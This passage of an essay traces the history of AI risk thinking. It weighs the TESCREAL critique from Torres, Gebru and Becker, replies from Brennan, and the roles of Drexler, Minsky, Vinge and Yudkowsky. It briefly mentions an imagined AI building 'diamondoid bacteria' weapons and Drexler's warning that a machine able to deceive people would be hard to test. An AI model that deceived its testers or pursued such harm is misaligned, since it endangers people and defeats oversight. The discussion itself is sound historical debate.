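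Their evidence is mostly that the same people and hopes appear in one group after another. Nick Bostrom, for example, was an Extropian before he became a leading longtermist. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres used the bundle to explain both the billions of dollars going into AI and the "AI doomerism" of people like Yudkowsky, who want to stop it. The overlap is real, and for AI risk it began before the date Torres gives. Hanson had met Drexler and the Xanadu programmers by the mid-1980s, and *Engines* and Foresight both date from 1986.

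The claim about eugenics needs separate evidence for each person. Drexler came to these subjects through space settlement and molecular biology, and for his chapters on AI he drew on people such as Minsky and Douglas Lenat. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres object to pursuing a supposedly safe general system whose applications are "undefined". Drexler made a similar objection in 2019, when he recommended systems with limited tasks.

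Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, took the criticism to a wider public in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that an "ideology of technological salvation" drives some of the richest people in the world, who treat every human problem as a technical one, expect the solutions to be very profitable, and hope to escape death. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity included perfect health and immortality.

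The physicist Richard Jones saw an earlier stage of this. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Becker's book, he recalls a Foresight weekend in 2005, where he argued that nanotechnology should be more like biology than Drexler's mechanical engineering. The guests included internet millionaires, senior figures from the defence industry and a few congressmen. Most expected Drexler's technology to bring abundance and end disease, and expected intelligent machines to merge with people or surpass them. Jones finds the same beliefs in Silicon Valley twenty years later, among people with far more money and political power. His recollection is good evidence that Drexler's circle and today's AI enthusiasts shared an outlook, but weaker evidence about the origins of AI safety, because he mostly describes hopes for these technologies rather than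 worries about their risks.

### How defenders of AI safety reply

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the criticism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. Someone who knows nothing about transhumanism will find the argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen hard to follow.

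People can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology. Brennan points out that an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the stars. According to Brennan, the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it": people who think AI may cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, and people who don't will worry more about something else.

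That is true if the risk is large. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act without counting anyone in the distant future. If the chance is one in a million, expected deaths fall to 8,000, and people who care mainly about the present could reasonably turn to malaria instead, while a longtermist would still give AI priority because of all the people who might never be born. So longtermism matters less the more dangerous AI is, and estimating that danger requires evidence about the machines rather than about the people who fear them.

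### Minsky on both sides

Minsky fits partly into each account. He was a highly honoured founder of AI, so he belongs with Turing and Good. But he also advised Foresight, the Extropy Institute and a cryonics organisation, and he looked forward to people moving their minds into machines. In public he was in some ways a more committed transhumanist than Drexler. He welcomed robots as humanity's children, while Drexler warned that machines might displace people without being better in any way that mattered.

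Drexler is almost as hard to place. He had an MIT doctorate, a prize-winning textbook and a famous supervisor, but most chemists rejected his central claim. An author who wants to give AI safety a respectable ancestry can mention Minsky without the nanotechnology he sponsored, and a critic can do the opposite. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) names neither man. It follows Yudkowsky from *Great Mambo Chicken* to Vinge and the online forums, but doesn't mention that *Great Mambo Chicken* had introduced him to Drexler's ideas.

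Watkins argues that Yudkowsky's real subject is his fear of death, and quotes what Yudkowsky wrote when his younger brother died in 2004. But Yudkowsky had finished *Creating Friendly AI* three years earlier, though he may already have feared death by then. Watkins believes that this fear explains both Yudkowsky's early hope that AI would save everyone and his later belief that it will kill everyone. If opposite conclusions both count as signs of the same fear, nothing Yudkowsky wrote could count against this explanation. Watkins admits, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all".

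### What a fringe origin or a famous sponsor can prove

An argument that anyone can check is no weaker because eccentric people believed it first. Good's point about the power switch would be just as strong if it had first appeared in *Extropy* magazine. A person's reputation matters when readers have to take their word for something, as they do with most forecasts. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* reports that, of seven futurists who made predictions in 1995, Drexler did worst. He had expected assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen bodies by 2026. That is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it has little bearing on his warning that a machine able to deceive people will be hard to test.

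Critics sometimes use the failure of nanotechnology to argue against AI risk as a whole. According to the EA Forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Torres cited "diamondoid bacteria", one of the weapons Yudkowsky imagines an AI building, as a reason to dismiss the danger, and called the idea "patently ridiculous". That objection works only if the AI needs that particular weapon. Philip Ball draws a more careful lesson in *Techno-pipe dreams*. He remembers when nanotechnology was expected to change everything, and warns readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" again.

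Ball is right that the same people can be wrong twice, but their forecasts for the two technologies have turned out very differently. *The slow road to digital matter*, also by Jones, recalls that Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive in about 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones thinks AI has undoubtedly made huge progress since then, but he sees almost none towards Drexler's machines. Anyone who had dismissed both forecasts because they came from the same enthusiast would have been right about nanotechnology but badly unprepared for AI.

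A famous sponsor can also make people too confident in an idea. Minsky's praise is evidence for Drexler's chemistry only if Minsky was less likely to praise bad chemistry than good. Some invented figures show why an endorsement counts for less outside the endorser's own field. Suppose a reader thinks Drexler has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and Minsky had an 80 per cent chance of praising sound chemistry and a 60 per cent chance of praising unsound chemistry. His approval should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 13 per cent. Minsky was a much better judge of computing. If he had only a 20 per cent chance of praising unsound work there, and the other figures were the same, his approval should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent.

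The foreword also does not support the case for AI risk, because Minsky left the warnings out of it. His afterword to *True Names* is a better source, because readers can judge the reasons he gave there without relying on his reputation.

The chemists' rejection of Drexler is also disputed. Jones thinks that American scientists marginalised Drexler unfairly, but calls him "interestingly wrong". J. Storrs Hall, the former moderator of sci.nanotech, blames the scientific establishment for the lack of progress, and believes that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have made the technology work. Jones replies that if Hall were right, somebody in Europe or Asia would have done it. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because McCray notes that governments around the world followed the American nanotechnology programme, so they may have copied its neglect of Drexler too.

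### Would the work have begun without the book?

McCray thinks thousands of researchers would be working on nanotechnology today even if Drexler had never written about it, though they might call it something else or be less united. The case that AI risk thinking would also have developed without him is at least as good, because eleven of Muehlhauser's thirteen ideas were in print before *Engines*.

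Vinge offers the clearest route independent of Drexler. He wrote about a coming singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983, three years before Drexler's book, and Yudkowsky chose his career because of Vinge's writing. Yudkowsky could also have learned about the intelligence explosion from Good, without Drexler. Others working in robotics reached similar conclusions. In 1997 Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, predicted in *March of the Machines* that machines would become more intelligent than people within a few decades and would threaten their existence.

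It is harder to say whether anyone would have founded an organisation by 2000. Good's arguments had been available for thirty years and nobody had founded one, which suggests that arguments were not enough. Foresight supplied a meeting place, a model for a small nonprofit and an audience that took such ideas seriously. But if computing power doubled every eighteen months, it grew roughly a million-fold between 1970 and 2000, so the subject would have seemed more urgent by 2000 anyway. Yudkowsky was already running an email list for singularitarians, and Brian Atkins could have found him there instead of at a Foresight gathering.

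Without *Engines*, Yudkowsky would also have missed the debate about replicators and active shields in which he first saw that humanity might not survive. He might have believed for longer that any superintelligence would be kind. But he would also have lacked his main reason for hurrying to build one, which was to have AI arrive before nanotechnology. It is therefore unclear whether the book made Yudkowsky, its most important early reader, more careful or less.

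The progress of AI itself is the strongest reason to think that people would eventually have started thinking about AI risk anyway. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Seeing what language models could do had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. He did not need assemblers, Foresight or the Extropians to reach that conclusion, but he reached it more than twenty years after the Singularity Institute opened.
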